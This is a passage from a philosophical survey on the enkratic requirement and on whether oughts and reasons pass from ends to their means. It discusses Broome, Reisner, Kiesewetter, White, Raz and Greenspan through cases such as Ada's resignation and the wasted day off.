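Way doesn't extend this treatment to means and ends, because a person is often permitted to choose any of several options. Suppose you could permissibly either go on holiday or give the money to charity. You intend to go on holiday but don't intend to book the ticket you know you need. You are incoherent, even though you are permitted to intend the holiday and permitted not to book a ticket, since you may give the money away instead. Because neither part is a mistake by itself, we need a requirement that concerns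 the combination.

Akrasia doesn't raise this difficulty. Someone who believes only that she *may* resign isn't akratic if she doesn't intend to. If resigning is merely permissible and she believes that she *should*, her belief is false. So Jane, with her blades of grass, may be violating a requirement that ordinary reasons can't replace, even if Ada isn't. We should be careful about applying results from one case to the other.

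### A belief on one side and an intention on the other

Reisner (2013), in *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?*, doubts that rationality requires us to intend what we believe we ought to do. He doesn't deny that the requirement is intuitively attractive, but he asks whether it would still count as a requirement of rationality if we admitted only requirements that we can explain by consistency.

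Many familiar requirements pass easily. Believing both a claim and its negation is a fault because the two contradict each other. The requirement to intend necessary means mirrors the valid inference from "I will do E" and "I will do E only if I do M" to "I will do M". Requirements about necessity also pass. If something is necessarily true, it is true, so nobody can consistently believe both that it is necessarily true and that it is false.

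"Ought" doesn't behave like "necessarily". With □ for "necessarily" and O for "ought", the difference is this:

- □p → p is valid.
- O(p) → p is not valid.

Ada believes that she ought to resign but doesn't intend to. Her belief that she ought to resign has a different content from the intention she lacks, which would be that she resigns. The first content doesn't entail the second, because people often fail to do what they ought, so she isn't logically inconsistent in having the belief without the intention.

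Reisner then tries a slightly wider notion of consistency, which he calls unity. Suppose a man believes that he ought to fear a hungry tiger and doesn't fear it. His attitudes are logically consistent, but by his own lights he isn't as he ought to be. Unity supports the requirement that, if you believe you ought to have some attitude, you have it. It doesn't directly support the enkratic requirement, because Ada's belief is about resigning and not about intending to resign. Compare:

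- Enkratic requirement: R(Ada believes that she ought to resign → she intends to resign)
- Matching requirement: R(Ada believes that she ought to intend to resign → she intends to resign)

If the only reasons to intend something are reasons to do it, the matching and enkratic requirements are nearly equivalent. They can conflict if there are also state-given reasons, which are reasons to have an intention but not to act on it. For example, someone offered money by an eccentric merely for intending to drink a toxin might conclude that she ought to intend to drink it but ought not to drink it. The matching requirement then requires her to intend to drink it, the enkratic requirement requires her to intend not to, and consistency forbids having both intentions. She could escape by giving up one of her beliefs, but it isn't clear what is wrong with holding both. Reisner suggests dropping the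 enkratic requirement because, of the three, it has the weakest claim to be a matter of consistency.

He is right to hedge his conclusion. Many philosophers of action think nobody can intend to do something while believing she won't do it. The person who receives the offer can foresee that, when the time comes, she will have no reason to drink the toxin and so won't. If she therefore can't form the intention, the matching requirement seems to be the problem instead, and the conflict may disappear. The conclusion also depends on explaining rationality in terms of consistency. Reisner describes Broome's own approach as broadly intuitive, and someone who starts from the intuition that akrasia is irrational may take the argument to show only that rationality involves more than consistency.

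Reisner thinks the enkratic requirement may be a requirement of agency even if it isn't one of rationality. People affect the world by forming intentions, so a person whose conclusions about what to do never led her to intend anything would be a defective agent. On this view, Ada violates a requirement of agency rather than one of rationality.

Non-cognitivists see a smaller gap between belief and intention, because they hold that judging that one ought to do something consists in a desire-like attitude, not a belief that describes a fact. But they need to avoid making akrasia impossible, as Hare did. Toppinen (2017), in *Enkrasia for Non-Cognitivists*, proposes that to think one ought to do something is, roughly, to desire it more strongly than any alternative. He outlines an account of the strength of desire on which people can intend to act against their strongest desires, although rationality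 requires their intentions and strongest desires to agree. Ada would then want most of all to resign, even while she books the auditors. This may sound wrong, and the account's success depends on whether "strongest" can mean something other than "most likely to be acted on".

### Huckleberry Finn and the nursing student

Other critics point to people who do better by acting against their own judgement. Nomy Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and sincerely believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong. Most readers think he did the right thing, and Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for it because he was responding to Jim's humanity, even though he had no principle requiring him to.

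Huck's case shows that an akratic person can act rightly and even admirably, but not that his state of mind was rational. Likewise, the fact that Ada ought to stay doesn't show that her state of mind is rational. Huck would have satisfied the enkratic requirement by deciding to hand Jim over.

According to Coates, Arpaly also argues that acting against one's judgement can be more rational than acting on it. Coates's own example is Alex, a nursing student who has lost interest in nursing and whose grades are slipping. Alex is good at repairing motorcycles and has been spending more and more time at a friend's repair shop. He still believes that he ought to finish his course, because nursing is respectable and people should finish what they start. He decides to leave and work at the shop anyway, and feels relieved, though he thinks he is making a mistake.

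Alex's talents and interests really do make leaving the better choice, and they are what moved him. His case differs from that of a hiker who wants to save a friend from snake venom but has mixed up the antidote and the poison. It would be irrational for her to reach for the vial that is in fact the antidote, because she is wrong about which vial is which. Alex has the relevant facts right but has drawn the wrong conclusion from them about what he ought to do. Coates accepts that Alex's intention is rational, since he would have it for the same reasons if he were fully rational. Alex would still be more rational if he gave up the belief that he ought to stay. So an akratic intention can be perfectly rational, even if it is never perfectly rational to combine it with the belief that one ought to do otherwise.

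Brunero (2013) likewise argues in *Rational Akrasia* that akrasia does not become rational just because the akratic person does what he has most reason to do. He is replying to Robert Audi and others who think that akrasia is sometimes rational. To show that it is, they would need a case where neither the belief nor the intention needs correcting. The toxin offer is a better candidate than Huck or Alex. If the money is a reason to intend to drink, and the person can form that intention, she may be right to have it while rightly believing that she ought not to drink. Reisner notes that this closely resembles a case of rational akrasia in Brunero's own paper. Such a case would show that the enkratic requirement has exceptions. Whether any such case exists depends on the disputed points about state-given reasons and intention, which Ada's case does not raise.

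### The same grounds

Alex's case is also a problem for one natural version of the requirement, that people must base their intentions on their beliefs about what they ought to do. If Alex had complied, he would have replaced a well-grounded intention with a badly grounded one. Coates adds that the fact that one ought to do something isn't a further reason to do it. He quotes Julia Markovits, who thinks that treating it as one would mean counting the same reasons twice.

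It isn't enough, however, for the belief and the intention to match. Ryan believes that he should diet and exercise for his health, but he is too lazy to intend to. Then his boss mentions her own new regimen and hints that he should try it. Ryan knows he ought to resist his tendency to be obsequious, but he takes up the regimen to please her. He now intends what he believes he should do, but only by accident, and he is no more responsive to his reasons than he was before. The same can happen with belief. A patient who can't bring himself to accept his doctor's prognosis might come to believe it because a tarot reader tells him the same thing.

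Coates therefore proposes that the belief and the intention must rest on the same considerations. He assumes that whatever supports believing that you should do something also supports intending to do it. If so, someone who lets a consideration count towards the belief but not towards the intention treats it inconsistently. Comparing contents, as Reisner does, would not reveal this inconsistency, because it lies in how the person uses her reasons. The proposal doesn't require the reasons to be good. Ann, another nursing student who would be better off elsewhere, believes that she should finish her course because nursing is respectable and she should finish what she starts, and she intends to finish it for the same reasons. She meets the requirement even though she is making a mistake.

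The assumption is doubtful where people rely on advice. The solicitor's word is a reason for Ada to believe that she ought to sign the form. It is less clear whether his word is also a reason to sign it, or only evidence that there are such reasons. Some philosophers think that any evidence that you ought to do something is a reason to do it. Coates can appeal to this view, but his proposal then depends on a controversial theory of reasons.

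Ada isn't relying on anyone's advice about the budget. She believes that she ought to resign because of the error, but the error has no influence on her plans, and she books the auditors because the charity needs her and her father needs the money. According to Coates, her fault is that she treats the error as a reason when she judges what she ought to do but not when she plans. If she came to intend to resign only because a firm nearer home had offered her a job, she would be in Ryan's position and still at fault.

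Ada might instead consider the error, the charity and her father both when she judges and when she plans, but give the error more weight when she judges. Her judgment and her plan would then respond to the same considerations, and she would still be akratic. Coates mentions a possible refinement: a person should also give each consideration proportionate weight in judging and in planning. He leaves open whether his account needs this, but Ada's case suggests that it does.

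Ada could become consistent by giving the error as much weight in her plans as she gives it in her judgement. She would then resign, and would be in the same position as Ann. She could also become consistent by giving the error as little weight in her judgement as she already gives it in her plans. Those plans, like Alex's decision to leave, respond to the better reasons.

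## How an ought passes from an end to its means

Ada can become consistent by changing her plans or by changing her mind about the budget error. If she could not change her mind, changing her plans would be her only means of becoming consistent. One might then argue that if she ought to be consistent, she ought to change her plans, because people ought to do whatever is necessary to do what they ought. This argument relies on a transmission principle, on which an ought or a reason for an end passes to the means to that end. Philosophers have proposed several such principles, and a counterexample to one often does not refute others.

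"Means" has a broad sense here. Flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the room to light up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, playing one bar can also be a means to playing a sonata, because it is part of playing it, and registering for a conference can be a means to attending, because it is a precondition.

### Necessary means and sufficient means

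The most familiar principle is that if you ought to do E, and doing M is a necessary means to doing E, then you ought to do M. Suppose Ada ought to file the charity's accounts this month, and the regulator accepts accounts only with a trustee's signature. Then she ought to get a signature.

A similar principle for reasons holds that if you have a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to E, then you have at least as strong a reason to do M. Suppose Ada has a reason to visit a friend in hospital, and she can get there before visiting hours end only by leaving work early. She then has at least as strong a reason to leave early. That doesn't settle whether she ought to, because the trustees may need her at a meeting.

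Some philosophers also think that a reason to pursue an end gives you a reason to take any sufficient means to it, even if other means would also work. If a bus and a taxi would each get Ada to the hospital, she has a reason to take each. The corresponding principle about oughts is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you ought to take a job in Alaska, and you could get there free on a merchant ship or by a flight that costs more than you would earn. Flying is a sufficient means, but presumably you ought not to fly.

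The drawbacks of a means matter in a different way when the means is necessary. Suppose a college can improve its policy only by a unanimous vote, and an old don resists every change, so that killing him is a necessary means to improving the policy. The principle about oughts does not imply that anyone ought to kill the don. Needing a murder to improve the policy is a strong reason against improving it, so presumably it is false that anyone ought to improve it. The principle about reasons is harder to defend here. An outweighed reason is still a reason, so if there is any reason to improve the policy, the principle implies that there is also a reason to kill the don, which many people would deny.

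### A wasted day off

John Broome's counterexample to the principle about oughts concerns a visit to the doctor. You ought to see your doctor today, which requires taking the day off work. If you took the day off, nothing would prevent you from going, but you wouldn't go. You would sit at home feeling anxious and get nothing done, which would be worse in every relevant respect than a day at work. The principle implies that you ought to take the day off, which many people find hard to accept because you would only waste it.

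Whether they are right depends on whether what you would freely do next can affect what you ought to do now. Actualists think it can, so they say you ought not to take the day off, because you would not use it to see the doctor. Possibilists think only what you can do matters. On their view, you ought to take the day off and see the doctor because you can do both, and your reluctance does not excuse you from doing either.

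Most actualists agree that reluctance doesn't excuse you from seeing the doctor. They therefore hold that you ought to see the doctor and that you ought to go to work, although you cannot do both. You can still avoid doing wrong, because if you took the day off and kept the appointment, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work.

Kiesewetter's *Instrumental Normativity* (2015) takes the possibilist side and defends the principle. One of his arguments, set out more fully in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* (2018), starts from the irrationality of akrasia. Suppose the actualists are right, and you correctly believe that you ought to see the doctor, that you ought to go to work, and that you can't do both. If you intend to do both, you knowingly have incompatible intentions. If you don't, you fail to intend something you believe you ought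 to do. Either way, your true beliefs about what you ought to do have made you irrational. Kiesewetter finds this absurd and concludes that if you ought to do each of two things, it must be possible to do both. He adds that a person who judges that she ought to do each of two incompatible things still has to decide between them, so her judgements can't be the conclusion of her deliberation.

An actualist could avoid the conflict by saying that, since you won't see the doctor, it isn't true that you ought to. Holly Goldman accepted this in 1976. But this view would let people escape an ought by being unwilling to comply, and Kiesewetter reports that this implication eventually led her to give up actualism.

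His other argument is about reasons. If Radiohead and Portishead are playing on the same evening, a reason to see Radiohead seems to be an equally strong reason not to see Portishead. Kiesewetter generalised this in 2015 to all incompatible options. The principle about oughts follows if what you ought to do depends on the balance of your reasons. Seeing the doctor is incompatible with not taking the day off. So every reason to see the doctor is an equally strong reason to take the day off, and every reason not to take the day off is an equally strong reason not to see the doctor. If your reasons on balance favour seeing the doctor, they also favour taking the day off.

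Still, you seem to get something right if you go to work because you know you would waste the day. Kiesewetter explains this with a wide-scope ought: you ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You could comply by going to work or by seeing the doctor. So, as with the wide reading of the enkratic requirement, we can't detach the second half and conclude that you ought to go to work.

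### White's objections

White replied in *Transmission Failures* (2017) that this wide ought has nothing to do with the wasted day. If seeing the doctor is enough to comply with it, then it seems to follow simply from the fact that you ought to see the doctor. But by the same reasoning, you ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you wear a tinfoil hat, even though you get nothing right by missing the appointment and wearing the hat.

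Kiesewetter answers that White is assuming that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it logically implies. Many philosophers reject this assumption, because it implies that anyone who ought to post a letter also ought to either post it or burn it. The assumption also supports the conclusion White rejects. You ought to take the day off and see the doctor, and doing both implies taking the day off, so it would follow that you ought to take the day off. This is a good answer to the tinfoil hat example, but it doesn't address a further point White makes. Suppose you know what you are like and consider arranging things so that you can't take the day off if you are unlikely to see the doctor. This seems sensible, but on Kiesewetter's view you ought not to do it, because it would stop you from doing something you ought to do.

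White also denies that the actualist verdict makes anyone irrational merely for believing the truth. In his version of the case, you believe you ought to see the doctor but can't bring yourself to intend it. You are already akratic, and your belief that you ought to go to work is a response to this failing. If you firmly intended to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work. White therefore allows that two oughts can conflict, provided that one holds only because you won't comply with the other.

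Kiesewetter replies that you needn't be akratic in Broome's case. You might not believe that you ought to see the doctor at all, and wasting a day off would be no more sensible then. He also argues that a belief can be a response to one rational mistake and the source of another. As long as you believe both oughts, you must either be akratic about one of them or have inconsistent intentions.

White's version probably doesn't involve a second mistake. You began by failing to intend to see the doctor although you believed you ought to. If you now conclude that you ought to go to work, and intend to, you are still akratic about the doctor, but you aren't akratic about going to work and your intentions don't conflict. Kiesewetter's other reply is stronger, because it shows that White can't explain every case of this kind by saying that the person was already akratic.

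One of White's objections to the argument about reasons uses his own case of a country doctor who learns that two patients are about to give birth at home and need her help. They live too far apart for her to attend both, and the first is at much higher risk. If a reason for one option is always an equally strong reason against its alternatives, she has decisive reason not to attend the second patient. But she is tired and has decided to go home to bed, so it would be disingenuous of her to say that she didn't help the second patient because the first needed her more. White proposes that reasons for one option count against another only when you would turn down the other option for the sake of the first. Your reasons to see your doctor would then count against going to work only if you would stay away from work in order to see your doctor.

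Kiesewetter responds that the tired doctor can't refuse the second patient for the sake of the first, because she knows she isn't going to help the first. The first patient's greater need may therefore be a reason not to go to the second even though it isn't *her* reason. This explains why her excuse is disingenuous, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that she still ought not to go to the second patient once she has decided not to go to the first.

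In another of White's cases, suppose that four remedies would cure your headache equally well, and that you could safely take the first three together but can't combine the fourth with any of them. Your reasons for the first three would then all count against the fourth, so it would follow that you ought not to take it, although it is just as good as the others and you need only one. Kiesewetter agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that the three reasons all derive from your reason to get rid of the headache, so they can't be added together. Similarly, if Anthony needs Bea's help with a bookshelf, the fact that *someone* needs her help doesn't give Bea a second reason to postpone her shopping.

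Kiesewetter concedes, however, that if two counters sell tickets for the same concert, being able to buy one at counter B is no reason at all against buying one at counter A. He therefore restricts his principle to reasons that you can't disregard without losing something, or at least expecting to lose something. He thinks that what you ought to do depends only on such reasons, and that the restricted principle therefore still supports the claim that oughts pass from ends to their necessary means.

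### Means that are both necessary and sufficient

A narrower principle avoids the dispute between actualists and possibilists over the day off:

You ought to do M if you ought to do E, doing M is necessary for doing E, and doing M would ensure that you do E.

Taking the day off is necessary for seeing the doctor but not sufficient. You could take it and stay at home, and in Broome's story you would. So the narrower principle doesn't imply that you ought to take the day off, and it would still hold even if you ought to go to work. It does apply to taking the day off, travelling to the surgery and seeing the doctor together, but actualists already accept that you ought to do all that. They deny only that you ought to take the first step if you won't take the rest.

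The objection disappears if taking the day off is enough to ensure that you see the doctor. Suppose your sister will be at home and is certain to get you to the doctor if you don't go to work. Then you wouldn't waste the day, and an actualist has no reason to tell you to go to work instead, because taking the day off would have the same outcome as seeing the doctor.

This restriction also avoids other standard objections. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can do so only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same situation, except that he is very likely to write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Procrastinate may have less reason to accept than Dispatch, and that it may be false that Procrastinate ought to accept. The case is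 an objection to principles about necessary means, but not to principles about sufficient means, because taking a sufficient means achieves the end.

Sufficient means can be superfluous instead. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. If she also gave him a second drug, it would neutralise the first and then combine with it into a third drug, which would relieve the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but she seems to have no reason to give it, however little it costs. A necessary means can't be superfluous in this way, because the end would not be achieved without it. A means that is both necessary and sufficient avoids both objections.

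The narrower principle also avoids a problem about chains of means. Suppose Kenny has a reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a necessary means to baking both, and baking a giant loaf that uses up all the flour is a sufficient means to baking a loaf. If reasons pass along both links, Kenny has a reason to bake the giant loaf, which would leave him unable to bake the cake. Under the narrower principle, his reason to bake both doesn't pass to baking a loaf, because baking a loaf isn't enough to ensure that he bakes both.

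The narrower principle doesn't cover most of what people do towards their ends, because those actions are not enough on their own to achieve them. The trustee's signature doesn't ensure that Ada files the accounts, so the principle can't explain why she ought to get it. Anyone who wants a complete account of means and ends will need more than this principle, and will have to decide what to say about the wasted day off. But the principle can be true without being complete, and it is enough for an argument about a means that satisfies both conditions.

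### Hunger and lunch

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, defends a much more permissive principle about reasons. If you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans open to you that would facilitate it. If Raz has an undefeated reason to be in Oxford, he has a reason to drive there, or to take the train or the bus, or to beg a lift, even if he has not made going to Oxford one of his ends. Similarly, even if Annabel cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old, it would be strange to say that she has a reason to feed the child but no reason to buy food.

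Reasons for the means depend on the circumstances more than the reason for the end does. You may have a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today, but if an air strike has grounded the planes, you have no reason to buy a ticket for today's flight. Raz adds in a footnote that there is apparently no reason to take a step towards an action you are certain not to perform, even if you could perform it. On this view, if you are certain not to see the doctor, you have no reason to take the day off as a step towards seeing her. Reasons for the means can also vary in strength, since each plan may have advantages and drawbacks that the end lacks.

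Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, asks whether having a reason to follow "any one" of the plans means having a reason to follow *each* of them. Suppose you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. If you have a reason to follow each plan, you have a reason to kill yourself. Broome thinks you plainly don't. He argues that even if you had only a very slight reason to stay alive, you ought to stay alive, and the fact that death would prevent hunger would not count against this at all.

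Raz accepted in his reply that there is a reason for each plan. Like Schroeder, who defended the claim that there is a reason to eat your car, he argued that such reasons sound absurd only because nobody would bother to mention them.

Broome's remark about a slight reason to stay alive doesn't refute this defence. Lunch would prevent hunger just as well as death would, so even the slightest reason to stay alive makes lunch the better choice. We would expect this whether or not avoiding hunger is also some reason to die.

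A better answer concerns what people are willing to call a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jan Gertken and Kiesewetter's objection to the defence. They point out that the reasons for saving a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reason for saving one other valuable painting, yet it isn't odd to say that there is a reason to save the one. So being heavily outweighed doesn't generally make a reason sound absurd. They also suggest making it explicit that "a reason" need not mean one worth attending to. Suppose a president with a mild headache could end it by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Even with that clarification, he still seems to have no reason to launch it.

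Their answer doesn't prove that the reason is absent, and someone who wants to keep Raz's principle can still insist that our intuitions about very weak reasons are unreliable. But we don't need the principle to explain why it makes sense to take the bus to Oxford. Gertken and Kiesewetter suggest that a reason for an end gives you a reason to take *some* means to it. You act on this reason if you take the bus, though you may have no separate reason to take the bus in particular. Similarly, Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay, had decisive reason to eat one of the piles but no decisive reason to eat either one in particular. Kiesewetter also accepts reasons for steps that belong to an optimal means, which include eating lunch but not killing yourself.

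To derive an unacceptable *ought*, a sceptic about the enkratic requirement can use the principle that an ought passes to means that are both necessary and sufficient. If a person can't give up her belief, forming the intention is the only way she can satisfy the wide-scope requirement, and it is also enough to satisfy it, so the sceptic doesn't have to claim that oughts pass to all necessary means. Nor does the sceptic need Raz's principle. At best, it would turn a reason to comply with the requirement into a reason to form the intention, and a defender could say that this reason is outweighed.

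## The argument from a belief the agent cannot change

Suppose Ada cannot stop believing that she ought to resign. She has read the trustees' message so often that she could recite it, and her conviction survives every reading. The argument against the wide reading then runs as follows:

1. Ada ought to make the conditional true, either by lacking the belief that she ought to resign or by intending to resign.
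2. She cannot lose the belief.
3. So intending to resign is the only way she can make the conditional true, and it is enough to make it true.
4. If a person ought to do something, and some means to it is both necessary and sufficient, she ought to take that means.
5. So Ada ought to intend to resign.

Ada ought to stay, so this conclusion is false, just as it was when the narrow reading led to it. Since the third step follows from the second, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the first, second or fourth step. Critics of the wide reading usually reject the first. They think that even if "ought" has wide scope, bootstrapping returns as soon as a person loses one of her ways of complying.

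The first step is stronger than the formula R(B → I), because it concerns what Ada ought to do and not only what rationality requires of her. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, explains why many philosophers accepted the stronger claim. If rational requirements are oughts that apply to combinations of attitudes, it is clear how rationality is related to what people ought to do. On that view, Ada's irrationality is one way of failing to do what she ought. Someone who thinks that people may have no reason to comply with rationality, just as they may have no reason to follow fashion, doesn't have to accept the first step.

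The fourth step is the narrower of the transmission principles. Broome suggested to Way that the case of the wasted day off refutes the argument, but, as Way replied, that case is not a counterexample to the narrower principle.

### Conditions that can no longer change

The idea that an unchangeable condition makes a difference comes from Patricia Greenspan's *Conditional Oughts and Hypothetical Imperatives* (1975). Philosophers were then puzzling over a case Roderick Chisholm had published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He isn't going to go. The first two claims suggest that he ought to tell them, and the last two suggest that he ought not to.

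Greenspan's solution was to make oughts relative to times. While the man can still go, his unwillingness to go doesn't mean he ought to keep quiet. Once it is too late to go, he ought to keep quiet, since the neighbours would otherwise wait for help that isn't coming. On her view, we can detach an unconditional ought from a conditional one when the person can no longer make the condition false. DeCew's *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (1978) discussed the suggestion that temporal restrictions would resolve the paradoxes. *Conditional Obligation* (1983), a Toronto dissertation, argued against Greenspan's treatment of detachment.

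The condition in Ada's case is her belief. While she can still give it up, the fact that she holds it doesn't let us infer that she ought to intend to resign. If she can't give it up, Greenspan's rule appears to allow the inference.

In *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007), Setiya used this idea to argue against the wide reading of means-end coherence. As Way presents the argument, you intend to smoke and psychologically cannot give up that intention, and you can smoke only if you buy cigarettes. Suppose you have conclusive reason to intend to buy cigarettes if you intend to smoke. Since you can't drop the intention to smoke, you can comply only by intending to buy cigarettes, so you seem to have conclusive reason to intend to buy them. But perhaps you ought not to smoke, in which case you ought not to intend to buy cigarettes either.

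The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives another example, in which a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He could become coherent by giving up the intention, giving up the belief, or intending the murder. We can conclude that he ought to intend the murder only if we suppose that he can change neither the intention nor the belief.

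To apply the argument to akrasia, we need to assume only that the agent can't change one attitude, the belief about what she ought to do. Kiesewetter applies the argument this way. According to a review in *Mind* of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he argues that detachment is a problem even for a wide requirement to intend to do a thing if you believe you ought to do it. The argument also suits akrasia better than it suits the smoking case, because people can normally abandon an intention by deciding to, but can't normally abandon a belief that way.

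The two applications also differ in how they relate to cognitivism about instrumental reason, which Setiya used the smoker to support. On this view, the demand to intend the means is really a demand on beliefs. For cognitivists, intending to smoke involves believing that you will smoke. If you also believe that you will smoke only if you buy cigarettes, you are committed to believing that you will buy them. Way explains that this view appealed to Setiya because reasons for belief don't pass from ends to means in the way that reasons for action do. Whether or not cognitivism is right about the smoker, it can't explain what is wrong with Ada in the same way, because her belief that she ought to resign doesn't commit her to believing that she will. She can consistently expect to be at her desk next spring. So a philosopher who gives up the wide requirement on means and ends in favour of cognitivism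 still needs a different account of akrasia.

### What Ada is unable to do

Way acknowledges that a permanently fixed intention to smoke may seem strange. Most people can decide against smoking, even if they will change their minds when offered a cigarette. He therefore offers a second case, modelled on Harry Frankfurt's examples about moral responsibility. An intervener wants you to intend to smoke and has the technology to make sure that you do. He will use it only if he thinks you are about to give up the intention. If you never waver, he does nothing, but you still cannot lose the intention.

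He has to act before you drop the intention. If he waited until you had dropped it and then restored it, you would comply for a moment without intending to buy cigarettes.

An intervener could preserve Ada's belief in the same way, but beliefs can be hard to give up even when no one intervenes. When we say that she "cannot" give hers up, we might mean that she can't do so right now, that she can't do so by choice, or that she can't do so even by re-examining the evidence. The argument is quite different depending on which we mean.

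Changing one's mind usually takes longer than making a decision. Some critics of the wide reading argue that their objection therefore needs only a belief that the agent cannot change immediately. Until Ada has had time to reconsider, she can be coherent only by intending to resign. The same is true of everyone and any belief they aren't already revising. The critics conclude that, on the wide reading, people are infallible about what they ought to do as long as they don't try to change their minds.

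This version of the argument assumes that people ought to be coherent at every instant. Suppose Ada would need an hour with the accounts to see how little the error mattered. The argument implies that she ought to spend that hour intending to resign, and then stop intending it. A defender of the wide reading can reply that she ought to become coherent within a reasonable time, and that spending an hour with the accounts is one way to comply. Someone who only replaces "rationality requires" with "ought" in Broome's formula can't give this reply, because the formula applies to the attitudes a person has at a given time. It would forbid Ada's combination of attitudes at nine o'clock even if she could give up the belief by ten. Anyone who wants to turn the requirement into an ought therefore has a reason to allow people some time to comply.

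Most philosophers think that nobody can start or stop believing something at will. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, defends this view, partly against criticism from Setiya. She distinguishes it from the claim that we have no control over our beliefs. We can bring ourselves to believe something "by a route", in Bernard Williams's phrase. If you want to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can flip the switch. If you want to believe that your children are safely at home, you can telephone, though what you end up believing will depend on who answers.

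Hieronymi doesn't think that belief would become voluntary if people could produce it in themselves more quickly. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community called Credam, whose members occasionally decide to believe something because it would be good to believe it. They succeed immediately and then forget how they came to believe it. Hieronymi interprets them as people who can *make* themselves believe things with unusual ease, so their beliefs are still products of actions rather than actions themselves. She argues that this is because believing and acting make a person answerable to different questions. If you believe that the butler did it, you have to answer for whether he did, and pointing out that the belief cheers you up doesn't answer that question.

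If Hieronymi is right, neither Ada nor anyone else can drop a belief by choosing to. But it doesn't follow that intending to resign is Ada's only way of complying. In the original story she can reread the trustees' message, ask a colleague how serious the error was, or look up what happened to other accountants who made similar mistakes, and any of these could lead her to give up the belief. The second step is true if "cannot" means "cannot by choosing", but then the third step doesn't follow.

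Ada can't be sure that any of these routes will work. She can choose to reread the message, but she can't choose to find it convincing. Still, a person can have a way of doing something without a guarantee of success. Someone who has lost her keys can find them by searching, even though the search might fail.

The argument needs an agent who cannot give up the belief even by re-examining the evidence. People without delusions or obsessions can be in this position too. In the version of the story where Ada has stolen the money, looking at the facts again would only confirm that she ought to resign. This case is no problem for the wide reading, because she really ought to resign and ought to intend to.

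The more interesting cases involve beliefs that are false but well supported. Broome's driver, for example, ought to turn left but has strong, misleading evidence that she ought to turn right. If she reviews her evidence before the junction, her belief will stay the same, and she has no time to find more. She therefore cannot change her belief before she has to turn, though nothing is wrong with her mind. The argument then implies that she ought to intend to turn right.

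How serious this problem is depends on what determines what people ought to do. Objectivists think that all the facts matter, so on their view the driver ought to turn left and the conclusion is false. They therefore face the argument even in ordinary cases of bad luck. Perspectivists think that only the person's information matters, so they can say that the driver ought to turn right and ought to intend to. They face the argument only when someone cannot change a belief that their information does not support. Ada's belief is like this if no amount of rereading would change it.

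Some philosophers would deny that such a state is a belief. Grace Helton defends what she calls the revisability view, on which a mental state is a belief only if it can be rationally revised. If no evidence could change Ada's mind, then on this view she doesn't believe that she ought to resign, even if she insists that she does. She would then satisfy the conditional without intending to resign, because she lacks the belief. The argument would fail because it depends on an impossible case.

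The revisability view is controversial, partly because it implies that a person with a completely immovable delusion doesn't believe it. The view also doesn't rule out the intervener. He can leave Ada's ability to weigh evidence intact and plan to use his machine only if she is about to change her mind. Her state can then still count as a belief, since she has the capacity to revise it but no opportunity to exercise that capacity successfully.

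The intervener makes the conclusion even harder to accept. Suppose he sits in the next building and, because Ada never wavers, never touches his machine. According to the argument, as long as the machine is plugged in, she ought to intend to resign, but if a cleaner unplugs it, this is no longer so. Unplugging it doesn't change the budget error, the charity's need for an accountant, her father's rent or anything in Ada's mind, so it is very hard to believe that it changes what she ought to intend.

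### Whether she still ought to give up the belief

One might object that Ada ought to give up her belief whether or not she can. We often criticise people for attitudes without checking whether they can change them. A man who despises his neighbours because of their religion ought to stop, and few people would withdraw this judgement on learning that he had tried and failed. Hieronymi's account of belief fits this practice, since it allows people to be answerable for beliefs they don't hold voluntarily. One might then conclude that Ada ought to comply with the requirement by giving up her belief, and that she doesn't have to intend to resign.

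Other philosophers hold that rationality can require a person to revise a belief only if she can do so with her present psychological mechanisms and skills. On their view, the objection fails if Ada's own psychology prevents her from revising her belief. It could still apply to the intervener case, where her skills are intact.

The argument still works even if Ada ought to give up her belief, because none of its steps assumes that her inability to do so excuses her. Way makes this point about the smoker. He grants that if the smoker has conclusive reason to give up his intention to smoke, despite being unable to, then it is even harder to see how he could have conclusive reason to intend to buy cigarettes. But that makes things worse for anyone who accepts the steps leading to the conclusion that he does. Similarly, someone who accepts the first and fourth steps, and adds that Ada ought to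 give up her belief that she ought to resign, is still committed to the false claim that she ought to intend to resign.

The objection may count more strongly against the fourth step, as Way also suggests. A natural explanation of why oughts pass to necessary means is that people ought to do only what they can, and the necessary means is the only way they can do what they ought. If oughts can demand what is psychologically impossible, this explanation fails when the impossibility is psychological. Ada would have two ways of satisfying the requirement. She ought to take one but can't, and it isn't obvious why that should mean she ought to take the other, which is the wrong one.

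### Whether the first step survives the loss of an option

Some oughts clearly behave as the argument assumes. If Ada borrows a library book, she ought to return it or pay for it. If she then leaves it on a train and can't get it back, she ought to pay for it. The requirement to return the book or pay for it still applies after she loses it, and paying is then the only way to comply.

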